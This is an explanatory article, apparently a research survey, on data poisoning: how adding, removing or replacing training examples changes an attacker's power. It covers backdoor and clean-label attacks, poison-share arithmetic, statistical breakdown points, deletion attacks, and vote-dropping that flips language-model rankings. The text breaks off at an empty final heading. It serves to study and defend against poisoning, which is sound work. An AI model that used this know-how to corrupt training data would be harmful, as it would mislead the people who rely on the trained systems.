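# Adding versus replacing training data in poisoning attacks

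## What it means to add, remove or replace training data

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the examples it learns from. The attacker corrupts the data but leaves the learning program alone, so that training produces the fault the attacker wants. Anyone who studies such attacks has to decide how much of the data the attacker can change. In an adding-only attack, the attacker adds new examples and all the old ones stay. In a replacing attack, every poisoned example takes the place of a clean one, so the training set stays the same size. Replacing therefore also removes good data, which is one reason why *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls replacing attacks "notably easier" than adding-only ones.

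### Training sets and what attackers want from them

A classifier's training set is a list of pairs, each with an input, such as a photograph or an email, and a label, which is the answer the model should give for that input. A learning algorithm takes the list and returns a model, which its makers then test on inputs that were not on the list.

Most current models reach their final form through many small corrections. The model contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, and a loss function measures how badly its answer on an example misses the label. At each step the algorithm takes a batch of examples, works out for each one which change in the parameters would reduce the loss, and moves the parameters a little way in the average of those directions. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write the step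 as

θ_new = θ_old − (α / |B|) · Σ ∇L(example),

where θ stands for the parameters, B for the batch, α for the length of the step and ∇L for the gradient, the direction in which the loss grows fastest. The sum runs over the examples in the batch.

Because training averages the influence of all the examples on the parameters, poisoned examples have to outweigh the clean ones that pull the parameters in other directions. An attacker can add poisoned examples, remove some of the clean examples that oppose them, or do both by replacing clean examples with poisoned ones.

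Poisoning attacks also differ in their goals. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts them into three kinds. An indiscriminate attack is meant to make the model less accurate overall. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes one that raised a spam filter's test error from 3% to 24% by adding 3% poisoned data, even though the filter's defences removed odd-looking examples before training. A targeted attack changes the model's answer on one or a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest of its behaviour as it was. For instance, a retailer might want a spam filter to catch one competitor's email without breaking the filter for everybody, which would reveal the attack. A backdoor attack trains the model to give the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a trigger,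 such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and to answer normally otherwise.

The term "clean-label" describes a restriction on the attacker's means, and it can go with more than one of these goals. In a clean-label attack the poisoned examples carry labels that look correct to a human, so an attacker can succeed even where experts check every label. The retailer comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, who also showed how to make such examples. Their attacker picks a target t, say a photograph of a fish, and a base b, say a photograph of a dog, and searches for the image p that minimises

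‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²,

where f(p) is the network's internal description of an image and β sets the balance between the two terms. The second term keeps p looking like the dog, so a human labels it "dog". The first pushes p towards the fish in the network's internal description. A network that learns to call p a dog then tends to call the fish a dog as well. When the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network, a single poisoned image was enough in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2% on average.

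An attacker's goal and method are separate choices. Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) state explicitly in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* that an attacker with a given goal might inject, eliminate or substitute data. Calling an attack "targeted" therefore doesn't indicate whether the attacker removed or replaced any clean data.

### Five operations on ten emails

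Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) formally define the operations in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*. In their definitions, the attacker turns a clean training set S into a poisoned set S′, and a budget b limits how much may change.

For example, suppose a training set contains ten emails, each described by its number of links. The emails with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 links are genuine, and those with 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 links are spam. A simple learner computes the average link count for each group, 3 for genuine emails and 8 for spam, and puts its cut-off halfway between them, at 5.5. It classifies any email above the cut-off as spam. The attacker has a budget of b = 2 and wants to raise the cut-off so that more spam gets through.

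| Operation | Condition on S′ | Example | Size of S′ | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | All of S, plus at most b further examples | Insert two 10-link emails with the label "genuine" | 12 | 6.5 |
| Remove | S with at most b examples missing | Delete the genuine emails with 1 and 2 links | 8 | 6.0 |
| Replace | Same size as S, with at most b examples different | Delete those two and insert two 10-link emails with the label "genuine" | 10 | 7.2 |
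| Flip a label | S with at most b labels different | Relabel the spam with 6 and 7 links as genuine | 10 | 6.5 |
| Add or remove | At most b examples of S missing and at most b new ones present | Delete the 1-link email and insert two 10-link emails with the label "genuine" | 11 | 6.8 |

These cut-offs are specific to this learner and these ten emails, and the operations could rank differently with another model. The cut-offs also depend on which emails are deleted. If the replacing attacker had deleted the genuine emails with 4 and 5 links, the cut-off would have risen only to 6.6. Gao and colleagues let the attacker choose which examples to replace, so their model is one of chosen replacement. In random replacement, the clean examples removed are a random sample.

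In a footnote, Gao and colleagues say that replacing is essentially as powerful as adding and removing together, except that it preserves the size of the set. Their add-or-remove attacker may delete up to b examples and insert up to b, so it can produce any set that b replacements can. The equivalence is only approximate because a replacing attacker can't produce every set that theirs can. The last row of the table ends with eleven emails, and a replacing attacker must always end with ten.

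An attacker that can only replace emails can still usually come close to deleting or inserting them. It can imitate a deletion by replacing the email with a copy of one that remains, and an insertion by putting the new email in place of a clean one that hardly affects the fit. These substitutions have a visible effect in a set of ten emails, but they should matter much less in a large set with many near-duplicates. Gao and colleagues use replacement to simplify the presentation, and they note that two of their theorems on when learning can succeed despite such attacks also hold for an attacker that adds or removes data.

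An attacker who can only add training data can insert poisoned examples but cannot remove clean ones. The poisoned examples can still outnumber the clean ones or each have more influence on the model.

### Editing an example replaces it

Flipping a label replaces a training example, even though the email itself doesn't change, because each example is a pair made of an email and its label. Flipping the label on a 6-link email from "spam" to "genuine" removes one clean example and adds one poisoned example, so the training set stays the same size.

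The same holds when an attacker adds faint noise to an image. If the noisy version overwrites the original, the original no longer affects the parameters. Sosnin and colleagues accordingly define substitution as removing some examples and adding an equal number of arbitrary ones, with label flipping and clean-label attacks as special cases. They also define an attacker who replaces clean examples in the same way but is weaker, because each altered example must stay within a fixed distance of its original.

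All this assumes that the edited point replaces the original, which it often does not. The attack in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) adds a point to the training set, although its first step resembles label flipping. It clones a training point and flips the clone's label, then shifts the clone step by step in the direction that most increases the model's error. The model is trained on the full original set plus the clone. With 100 training images of handwritten digits, one such point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

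### Which research assumes which attacker

Xu and colleagues write that indiscriminate attacks usually add data to an intact clean set, while targeted attacks replace part of the set by putting noise on clean examples. They suggest that replacement could suit targeted attacks because it keeps the classes balanced. The original papers only partly support this account.

Indiscriminate attacks mostly add data. Biggio and colleagues do so because an attacker usually cannot access an existing training database but may be able to supply new data to it, for example where the defenders collect malware samples from the web. Koh and colleagues also add their poison to a clean set, which they leave intact. Some indiscriminate attacks replace data instead. Cinà and colleagues describe indiscriminate attackers as either injecting new samples or perturbing existing ones, and their survey covers label-flip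 attacks, which mislabel part of the existing training set.

Targeted attacks are harder to classify. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, try to make a network classify a particular frog image as a ship. The victim fine-tunes an existing network on 500 small images, 50 from each of ten classes, and the attacker makes five poisoned ships from the first five ship images in that set. The researchers write that the attacker "injects" the poison and never state outright that the five originals are removed. But they still describe a training set of 500 images, and keeping the originals would make it 505, so the poisons probably replace them. Taking the first five ships also suggests that the attacker didn't try to benefit from choosing which images to remove.

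*Poison Frogs!* adds training data, although Xu and colleagues list it among the replacing attacks. In it, Shafahi and colleagues build their poisons from test-set images and train on the clean data plus the poison. The victim in the single-image experiment starts with 900 dog images and 900 fish images, and the paper reports 1,801 training examples, one more than the clean total.

A paper's wording and notation are poor evidence of whether an attack adds or replaces data. "Inject" can mean either. Xu and colleagues specify an attacker who replaces data, but they write the poisoned training set as the clean set joined with the poison, as one would for an addition. They note in a footnote that the clean set may have changed. The number of training examples before and after the attack is a safer guide, when authors give it.

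Papers that aim to prove results often prefer replacement because a fixed dataset size is convenient. Sosnin and colleagues assume that each poisoned example takes the same position in the same batch as the example it replaced, so the clean and poisoned training runs line up step by step. Adding an example would disrupt this alignment.

### Counting the poison

Let n be the number of clean examples before the attack, m the number of poisoned examples the attacker inserts and r the number of clean examples the attacker removes. The model then trains on n − r + m examples. An attack that only adds data has r = 0, and one that replaces data has r = m.

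There are two common ways to turn these numbers into a percentage. The poison ratio, ε = m/n, divides the number of poisoned examples by the size of the original clean set. The poison share, λ = m/(n − r + m), divides it by the size of the set the model trains on. The two are equal for a replacing attack, but the share is smaller for an adding-only attack. For example, adding two poisoned emails to ten clean ones gives a ratio of 2/10 and a share of 2/12.

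Notation varies between papers. Koh and colleagues use ε for the poison ratio, while Xu and colleagues use it for the poison share. Gao and colleagues use m for the size of the whole training set, and Sosnin and colleagues use n for the attacker's budget. Before comparing results for "1% poison" in two papers, a reader has to check the denominator of each percentage and whether any clean examples were removed.

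## How a fixed training-set size changes the attacker's budget

An attacker with 500 poisoned examples gets slightly more out of them by replacing clean examples than by adding to them, because the same 500 then make up a larger part of a smaller set. The formula for the poison share, λ = m/(n − r + m), gives the size of the advantage. For an adding-only attacker it comes to m/(n + m), and dividing top and bottom by n turns this into ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the poison ratio. For a replacing attacker the share is ε itself. The gap between the two shares is therefore

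ε − ε/(1 + ε) = ε²/(1 + ε).

When ε, the number of poisoned images divided by the original training-set size, is small, the poison share is lower by roughly ε² if the attacker adds images instead of replacing clean ones. For example, with 500 poisoned images and an original training set of 50,000 clean images, ε is 1%. The poison share is 0.990% if the attacker adds the poisoned images and 1.000% if they replace clean ones, a difference of about 0.01 percentage points.

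The gap grows quickly as ε increases, from 0.9 percentage points at ε = 10% to 16.7 points at ε = 50%. At ε = 100%, the adding-only attacker has added one poisoned example for every clean one and controls half of the training set, while the replacing attacker has replaced all of the clean data.

### What a given share costs

An attacker may instead start from the share they want and ask how many poisoned examples it takes. Solving the two formulas for m gives λn/(1 − λ) additions or λn replacements. For the set of 50,000 images, rounding up to whole images, the numbers are:

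| Poison share wanted | Additions | Replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 506 | 500 |
| 10% | 5,556 | 5,000 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| 90% | 450,000 | 45,000 |
| 100% | Impossible | 50,000 |

An attacker who can only add data needs 1/(1 − λ) times as many poisoned examples as one who replaces data to reach the same poisoned share λ of the training set. That is about 1% more at a share of 1%, twice as many at 50%, and ten times as many at 90%.

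Only an attacker who replaces data can make the training set 100% poison, since one who only adds data leaves the clean data in place. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) identifies this case, λ = 1, with "unlearnable examples", data altered throughout, often to protect them from unwanted use, so that a model trained on them performs badly. Lu and colleagues point out that research on this case obscures the effect of the poison share, because an attack that works when the attacker controls every example may fail when clean data remain. They prove that some attacks do fail below a certain share.

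### The clean examples that would have pulled the model back

The share matters because of how training combines the examples. Lu and colleagues consider an attacker who wants training to end at particular parameters, for instance those of a model that misclassifies most inputs. Training can settle there only if the average gradient over the whole training set is zero at those parameters. Otherwise the next step would move the model away. They write the condition as

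(1 − λ) · g_clean + λ · g_poison = 0,

where g_clean is the average gradient over the clean examples and g_poison is the average over the poisoned ones. At the attacker's chosen parameters the clean examples usually pull the model back towards a good fit, and the poison has to cancel that pull.

For an adding-only attacker, λ is ε/(1 + ε). Multiplying the condition by 1 + ε gives

g_clean + ε · g_poison = 0.

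For random replacement, λ is ε. The surviving clean examples are a random sample, so in a large set their average gradient is close to that of the full clean set, and the condition becomes approximately

(1 − ε) · g_clean + ε · g_poison = 0.

The poison term is the same in both conditions. The replacing attacker's advantage lies entirely in the clean term, which has shrunk by the factor 1 − ε because some of the examples that pulled the model back are gone. At a ratio of 1%, an average poisoned example has to pull 100 times as hard as an average clean one if the attacker adds, and 99 times as hard if they replace. At a ratio of 50%, it has to pull twice as hard or only equally hard. (If the attacker chooses which examples disappear, g_clean itself changes as well.)

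In a small example, Lu and colleagues fit a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no classification, to three training points, two labeled "positive" and one labeled "negative". The fitted model gives every input a 67% chance of being positive. The attacker wants to double the model's parameters, which would raise that chance to 80%. Lu and colleagues calculate that this requires a poison set about 67% as large as the clean set.

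Counting labels gives almost the same answer. With 1,000 copies of each point, 2,000 of the 3,000 clean examples are positive. An adding-only attacker who inserts 2,000 more positives at the same spot as the negatives raises the positive share to 80% (4,000 of 5,000). An attacker who replaces a random sample reaches the same share with only 1,200 poisoned examples. The sample removes about 800 positives and 400 negatives, so the final set has 2,400 positives and 600 negatives. Poison makes up 40% of the training set in both cases, but the replacing attacker uses 800 fewer poisoned examples.

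This saving depends on each poisoned example having limited influence. In logistic regression, one example's influence against the clean data is bounded, so an attacker needs many examples to reach a distant target. Least-squares regression has no such bound, because an example's influence grows with its distance from the model's prediction. Lu and colleagues prove that an attacker who can choose extreme values can reach any target parameters with any positive share of poison. In that case, it hardly matters whether the attacker adds or replaces examples.

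The arithmetic also implies that adding and random replacement should give similar results at low ratios, and Lu and colleagues measured only a slight difference at a ratio of 3%.

### When the trainer draws a fixed number of examples

So far the adding-only attacker has made the training set larger. But the trainer may decide in advance how many examples to use and draw them at random from whatever is available. Suppose the trainer wants 50,000 images and the attacker has added 500 poisoned ones to a pool of 50,000 clean ones. The random draw then leaves out 500 of the 50,500 images, on average about 5 poisoned and 495 clean.

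The model therefore trains on about 495 poisoned images and 49,505 clean ones. Randomly replacing 495 clean images with poisoned ones would have produced the same mix, although here the attacker removed nothing. The number of poisoned images varies from draw to draw, usually between 490 and 499. In general, if the trainer draws as many examples as there were clean ones originally, m additions have the same effect on average as m/(1 + ε) random replacements. With 50,000 additions, about 25,000 are drawn and replace the same number of clean images.

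The draw leaves the poison share at 0.990% on average but reduces the number of clean examples the model learns from, as a replacing attack would. A trainer who keeps all 50,500 images but runs a fixed number of training steps creates a similar trade-off, because each step used on a poisoned image could have been used on a clean one. A fixed token budget for a language model has the same effect.

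A random draw drops few of the attacker's additions when the pool is only slightly larger than the training set, but most of them when the pool is much larger. If the attacker adds 500 images to a pool of 500,000 clean ones and the trainer still draws 50,000, only about 50 of the additions reach the model. Replacing 500 images in that pool would also leave about 50, whereas an attacker who could replace images after the draw would keep all 500. For poison that enters before a random draw, n, the denominator of the poisoning ratio, should therefore be the number of clean examples in the pool. Dividing the 500 additions by the size of the final training set would give 1%, ten times the true 0.1%.

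### Breakdown points in statistics

The choice between adding and replacing data also arises in statistics. In 1983 David Donoho and Peter Huber defined a finite-sample breakdown point, the smallest fraction of arbitrary values that can push an estimate beyond any limit. *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points* (Serfling, 2009) gives the two versions in common use. If k_A is the smallest number of added values that can cause breakdown in a sample of N values, the addition breakdown point is k_A/(N + k_A). If k_R is the smallest number of replacements that can cause breakdown, the replacement breakdown point is k_R/N. Both fractions are poison shares in the sense used here.

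To move the median of 100 values without limit, an attacker must add 100 enormous values or replace 50 of the originals with enormous values, although the attacker's share of the final data is 50% in both cases. With 99 additions, the median of the 199 values is still the largest original value. With 100, it is the average of the largest original value and an enormous one, so there is no limit to how far it can move. Replacing 50 values also removes the limit, because the two middle values are then one original and one enormous value.

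The mean is far more fragile. A single value can move it without limit, so its breakdown point for 100 values is 1/101 when the attacker adds values and 1/100 when the attacker replaces them. The mean is the simplest least-squares fit, and Lu and colleagues connect their result on least-squares regression to this weakness.

Researchers have disagreed about whether addition or replacement is better. Serfling reports that some prefer addition because it is easier to calculate and doesn't require them to specify which original values disappear. Others prefer replacement because it concerns only the data set at hand and avoids the question of what it means to add observations. Liu, Zuo and Wang (2016), in *Finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median*, also mention that replacement is arguably closer to how contamination happens in practice, though they use addition.

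Until 2001, researchers often worked out whichever version of the breakdown point, addition or replacement, was more convenient for their estimator, and nobody had formally studied how the two were related. *Some quantitative relationships between two types of finite sample breakdown point* (Zuo, 2001) showed how to get either one directly from the other. The conversion requires that breakdown depend only on the sample size, not on the values in the sample, and that k_A equal a fixed multiple of N plus a constant, rounded to a whole number.

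A lemma of Serfling's illustrates the idea behind such a conversion. Replacing k of N values is the same as deleting k and then adding k new ones to the remaining N − k. In the median example, replacing 50 of 100 values is the same as adding 50 to the other 50, and a sample of 50 breaks down at exactly 50 additions. If k_A is N + c for some whole number c (0 for the median), Serfling derives that k_R is (N + c + 1)/2, rounded down.

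A less familiar example is least median of squares, a regression method that minimises the median of the squared errors instead of their sum. With five coefficients, it has c = −7. For 100 observations, the attacker needs 93 additions (48.2% of the enlarged sample) or 47 replacements (47%). The shares differ slightly because of rounding and the different sample sizes, but the difference disappears as the sample grows. In large samples, the two counts are related as in the table for the 50,000 images. If both breakdown points approach λ, the attacker needs about λN/(1 − λ) additions or λN replacements.

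After Zuo's result, the choice between the two versions is largely a matter of convenience for estimators that meet its conditions. Serfling jokes that it grants "a pardon" to authors who compare one estimator's addition breakdown point with another's replacement breakdown point. This applies only to breakdown points expressed as shares of the contaminated dataset. Someone who compared the raw counts for the median, 100 additions and 50 replacements, would wrongly conclude that it is twice as robust to additions as to replacements. Comparing poisoning attacks by the number of examples or by the ratio m/n invites the same mistake.

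Both versions remain in use. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, start with h good observations and add arbitrary ones until there are n. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, keep n fixed and replace observations. They ask how many replacements it takes to move an estimate by a set amount. This is closer to a poisoning attacker's question, since an attacker rarely needs an infinite error.

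Serfling extends the equivalence to estimators whose breakdown depends on the values in the sample, and states that the two breakdown points still approach the same limit whenever both have one. But Li and Zhang (1998), in *Breakdown properties of location M-estimators*, had already found that the replacement breakdown point approaches a smaller value than the addition breakdown point for one class of estimators. These estimators choose a central value by minimising the total penalty for its distances to the data, where the penalty for any one observation is capped.

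Li and Zhang's result looks like the one to trust, because Serfling's argument for the general case has a gap. Serfling shows that replacing one group of observations doesn't cause breakdown, then concludes that replacing any other group of the same size wouldn't either. That step is sound when only the sample size matters. But the replacement breakdown point is defined by the worst possible choice of observations to remove, and with these estimators the observations near the centre do the most to hold the estimate in place.

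## What the attacker gains by choosing which clean examples disappear

An attacker who replaces training data removes clean examples and inserts poisoned ones, while an adding-only attacker only inserts. Removal makes the poison a larger share of the training set, and it can also eliminate the clean examples that most limit how far the poison can shift the model, such as the central observations in Li and Zhang's estimators. The attacker gets only the larger share by replacing examples at random, but gets both benefits by choosing which ones to remove.

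### Adding as a special case of replacing

Statisticians often describe contaminated data as a mixture,

(1 − λ)F + λH,

where F is the distribution of the clean data, H is the distribution of the poison and λ is the poison share. The factor 1 − λ shrinks every part of the clean data equally. Adding poison has this effect, and so, in a large set, does random replacement.

An attacker who chooses what to remove has more options. If G is the distribution of the removed examples, the result is

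F − λG + λH.

Setting G equal to F gives the mixture again. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2019) also note in *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* that mixture contamination is the special case of replacement in which the removed part has exactly the same distribution as the original data.

A replacing attacker can set G equal to F, so they can do at least as well as an adding-only attacker with the same poison share. An estimator's breakdown point is therefore never higher under replacement than under addition, though Raymaekers and Rousseeuw note that the two breakdown points are often equal. They find that this is true for rank correlations, which measure how closely two variables agree in their ordering. If the variables agree perfectly at first, a replacing attacker does the most damage by moving the highest and lowest values of one variable past the opposite end of the range.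 An adding-only attacker can get the same pattern by placing outliers beyond both ends.

Even where the breakdown points are equal, the attacker who chooses may do much more damage at smaller shares.

### The median of 1,000 values

Suppose an attacker has 100 very large values with which to raise the median of 1,000 clean values. Adding them makes a set of 1,100, whose median lies halfway between the 550th and 551st values. These are also the 550th and 551st clean values, because the poison values are all at the top. The median has therefore moved from the 50th to the 55th percentile of the clean data.

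If the attacker replaces 100 random values instead, 900 clean values remain, and the median lies just above the 500th of them. Since 500 is 55.6% of 900, the median is at about the 55.6th percentile of the original clean data. If the attacker replaces the 100 lowest values, the 500th remaining clean value originally ranked 600th, so the median reaches the 60th percentile.

| Attacker's action | Size of the set | New median, as a percentile of the clean data |
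|---|---|---|
| Add 100 very large values | 1,100 | 55 |
| Remove the 100 lowest values | 900 | 55 |
| Replace 100 random values | 1,000 | 55.6 on average |
| Replace the 100 lowest values | 1,000 | 60 |
| Replace the 100 highest values | 1,000 | 50 |

Replacing the lowest values moves the median 5 percentage points further than adding does. The fixed size of the set accounts for about 0.6 points of this difference, and the choice of which values to replace accounts for the other 4.4, or 89%.

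Removing the 100 lowest values moves the median exactly as far as adding 100 very large ones, because the median depends on how many values lie on each side of it. But an attacker who replaces the 100 highest values with very large ones doesn't move the median, because the values removed were already above it.

For any poison ratio ε below 50%, the median ends up at these fractions of the clean data:

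- adding: (1 + ε)/2
- random replacement: 1/(2(1 − ε))
- replacement of the lowest values: 1/2 + ε

The total advantage of chosen replacement over adding is ε/2, and the fixed dataset size accounts for a fraction ε/(1 − ε) of it. This is about 1% when ε is 1%, 11% when ε is 10%, and 50% when ε is one third. The fraction approaches 100% as ε approaches 50%, because replacing half of the values at random is enough to move the median arbitrarily far.

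In a logistic regression example from Lu and colleagues, an attacker needed 2,000 additions or 1,200 random replacements to raise the share of positive labels to 80%. By the same count of labels, 400 replacements are enough if the attacker removes only negatives. At this high poisoning ratio, keeping the dataset's size fixed saves 800 poisoned examples, and choosing which clean examples to remove saves another 800.

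### Removal on its own

Removing examples without inserting any isolates the effect of choosing which ones to remove. In a sample of 10,000 values from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the largest 100 average about 2.67. Deleting them lowers the total by about 267 and leaves 9,900 values with a mean of about −0.027. Deleting 100 random values doesn't change the mean on average, and a single draw typically shifts it by only about 0.001 in either direction.

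A shift of 0.027 is small, but it does not shrink as the sample grows. The standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty about a mean, does shrink, from 0.01 for 10,000 values to 0.001 for a million. Deleting the top 1% therefore moves the mean by about 2.7 standard errors in the smaller sample and 27 in the larger one.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, show that the same is true of many other estimates, including regression coefficients. They approximate the largest change that an analyst can cause by deleting a fraction α of the data as

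change ≈ noise × shape.

The noise measures how variable the estimate is before accounting for sample size. The shape depends mainly on α, the fraction of data deleted. For α = 1%, the shape is 0.0266 if the data points' influences are normally distributed, and at most √(α(1 − α)), or about 0.1, for any distribution. Deleting 1% of a sample can therefore move its mean by at most about 0.1 standard deviations, whereas inserting a single extreme point can move it by any amount.

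Finding the best examples to delete is hard because there are more than a billion ways to delete 4 data points out of 400, and rerunning a one-second analysis for each would take over 33 years. Broderick and colleagues instead calculate, for each data point, how much the estimate would change if that point counted slightly less. They delete the points with the largest effects in the desired direction and rerun the analysis once to check the result. If the rerun reverses the original conclusion, the reversal is real, although deleting fewer points might also have reversed it.

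They tried this on a study of Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Oregon had allocated places by lottery, and the original researchers found that winning improved seven measures of health, most of them with strong statistical support. For most of the measures, deleting around 0.5% of the more than 20,000 people in the data reversed the direction of the effect, and deleting about 1% usually made the reversed effect statistically significant. For one measure, deleting only 10 people made the original effect lose its statistical significance.

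In a study of small loans to about 16,500 Mexican households, deleting a single household turned an estimated loss of profit into a gain. This is weaker evidence than the previous result because the original estimate, −4.55 dollars per fortnight with a standard error of 5.88, was too uncertain to show whether profit fell or rose. Deleting 15 households is more informative because it produced a significant gain of 7.03 dollars. Other findings that Broderick and colleagues examined still held after they deleted 5% or even 10% of the data.

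*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a more recent study that Broderick also worked on, applied the method to rankings of language models. On Chatbot Arena, users compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. A statistical model then scores each language model so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. The researchers found that deleting 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first.

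Both votes recorded losses by the second-placed model, a version of GPT-4, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such losses are very unlikely under the scoring model, so each one lowers the loser's score much more than an ordinary defeat. The top two models must also have had nearly equal scores for removing two votes to swap them. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, Huang and colleagues had to delete 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%.

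### Removing images from a network's training set

Deleting training examples can also change a neural network's answers. *Datamodels* (2022), by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, studies this using CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The researchers trained up to 300,000 networks on random subsets of these images. For each test image, they then fitted a linear formula that takes the list of training images a network has seen and predicts how confidently it will give the right answer. The weights in the formula indicate which training images the right answer depends on most.

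Ilyas and colleagues used these weights to choose a different set of training images to delete for each of 300 test images, then retrained networks without them. For about half of the test images, they estimate that deleting 250 or fewer training images, at most 0.5% of the training set, is enough to make networks misclassify the image. For a fifth of the test images, fewer than 40 deletions are enough. Retraining confirmed that, in over 90% of the 300 cases, networks trained without the chosen images misclassified the test image on average.

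How the images were chosen made a large difference. Ilyas and colleagues also tried other methods, such as deleting the images most similar to the test image in a network's internal representation. The best of these required more than 600 deletions to reach the same fifth of test images, about 15 times as many.

The researchers also chose training images to relabel instead of delete. Relabelling 35 well-chosen images was enough to flip the prediction for half of the test images, compared with 250 deletions. Relabelling replaces the original image with a mislabelled copy. If the effects of removal and insertion simply added up, removal would account for only about a seventh of the total effect, and an attacker who left the originals in place would need about 41 mislabelled copies instead of 35.

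This estimate is rough, because the effects of training examples may not simply add up. But it suggests that an attacker can gain less by choosing which examples disappear than the median would imply. Removing a value shifts a median as much as inserting one does, whereas a wrong label seems to affect these networks much more than a missing image does.

*Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (Barash, Farchi and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that only deletes training examples. The attacker wants the model to give one test example, the target, a particular wrong label, and may delete at most √n of the n training examples. This is a clean-label attack because every remaining example is genuine. In the simplest version, the attacker deletes the examples most similar to the target, except those with the label the attacker wants. In a stronger version, the attacker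 tries many sets of deletions on a copy of the victim's learning algorithm and keeps improving the best ones.

In one experiment, the attacker deleted 20 of 400 images of two handwritten digits. When the attacker knew exactly how the victim would train, the stronger version of the attack succeeded in every trial against a small neural network and in 82% of trials against a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. When the attacker had to practise on a differently configured model of the same type, success fell to 27% against the neural network and 15% against the support vector machine. The simple version, which needs no practice model, succeeded in 45% of trials against the neural network. Overall accuracy barely changed in any of the experiments.

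Barash and colleagues also tested the simple version on larger networks that others had pretrained on different images. These networks then learned the ten CIFAR-10 classes from 2,500 images, and the attacks succeeded 14–25% of the time. On the two networks that also appear in an earlier benchmark of poisoning attacks, the average success rate was 14.5%, compared with 8.5% in the benchmark.

These training sets were small and the budgets fairly large, up to 5% of the data, so the success rates may not carry over to a large training set. Barash and colleagues also point out that defenders who know how large the dataset should be might notice the missing examples. An attacker who replaces examples avoids this because the dataset stays the same size.

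### What the attacker has to know

An attacker who knows the distribution that the data come from can make some good choices without seeing the training set. To lower the mean of standard normal data, the attacker can delete every value above 2.33, which removes about 1% of any large sample. To raise the median, the attacker can replace any values from the lower half. But nobody could have picked out the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena without seeing the votes, because their importance depended on chance features of that particular sample.

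Deng and colleagues call an attacker who sees the training set before acting "data-aware". A "data-oblivious" attacker knows the learning algorithm and the data distribution but has to choose the poison before the sample exists. Deng and colleagues compare the two attackers on the Lasso, a form of regression that selects a few relevant features by setting most coefficients to zero. A researcher might use it to find the genes that predict a disease. The attacker adds k examples of limited size to change which features the Lasso selects.

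If there are very many irrelevant features, at least one will probably, by chance, be close to being selected, and a few poisoned examples can get it selected. A data-aware attacker can look for this feature, but a data-oblivious one has to guess, because every irrelevant feature is equally likely to be the vulnerable one and the limit on the size of the poisoned examples prevents an attack on all of them at once. Deng and colleagues prove that this can make the gap between the two attackers' success rates almost as wide as possible. In some settings, for example, the data-aware attacker succeeds at least 99% of the time and every data-oblivious attacker at most 1% of the time.

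Seeing part of the data sometimes helps an attacker very little. In an experiment with data on nearly 20,000 genes from 187 smokers, an attacker who saw half of the data still could not identify the most vulnerable feature. With images of handwritten digits, which are less noisy, the number of poisoned examples the attacker needed fell faster as the attacker saw more of the data.

Deng and colleagues prove their result for added data, but an attacker who removes data can also exploit chance features of the sample. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme example of an algorithm that counts the heads in a series of coin flips and reports whether the number is divisible by 100. An attacker who sees the flips can always change the answer by deleting at most 99 heads. An attacker who can only change the coin's bias beforehand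 has almost no influence on the answer when there are many flips.

A defender can remove much of this advantage by collecting more data than needed and training on a random subset. The attacker can still exploit chance patterns in the full dataset but cannot predict which examples the defender will draw. Blanc and colleagues prove that this works against added data, and they note that the Lasso in Deng and colleagues' study would have withstood the data-aware attacker if it had been trained on a random subsample. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extend the proof to other kinds of corruption, including removal and replacement.

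Deng and colleagues argue that keeping training data secret can be a useful defence, while Blanc and Valiant conclude that secrecy adds little robustness. Their theorems are compatible because Deng and colleagues compare the attackers against one fixed algorithm, whereas Blanc and Valiant let the defender change the algorithm and collect more data. Blanc and Valiant's guarantee may require far more data, since the bound on the size of the collection grows with n⁴ for an algorithm that uses n examples. An algorithm that trains on 1,000 examples might need on the order of a trillion. Smaller collections may be enough in practice, but Blanc and Valiant prove that some tasks require many more examples when the attacker can see the sample before removing data.

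Subsampling also doesn't protect against an attacker who chooses what to delete based only on the distribution. If the attacker has deleted every value above 2.33 from the collection, a random subsample of what remains won't contain any either.

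## Measured differences and comparisons between published attacks

An attacker who poisons a few per cent of a training set should gain little by replacing random clean examples rather than adding poisoned ones to them. Lu and colleagues tested this by running the same attack both ways on images of handwritten digits, at a poison ratio of 3%. Replacing lowered accuracy by 0.07 to 0.25 percentage points more than adding did. Published attacks also differ in training-set size, choice of target and the attacker's knowledge, and these differences can change an attack's measured success by tens of percentage points.

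### The same attack with and without removal

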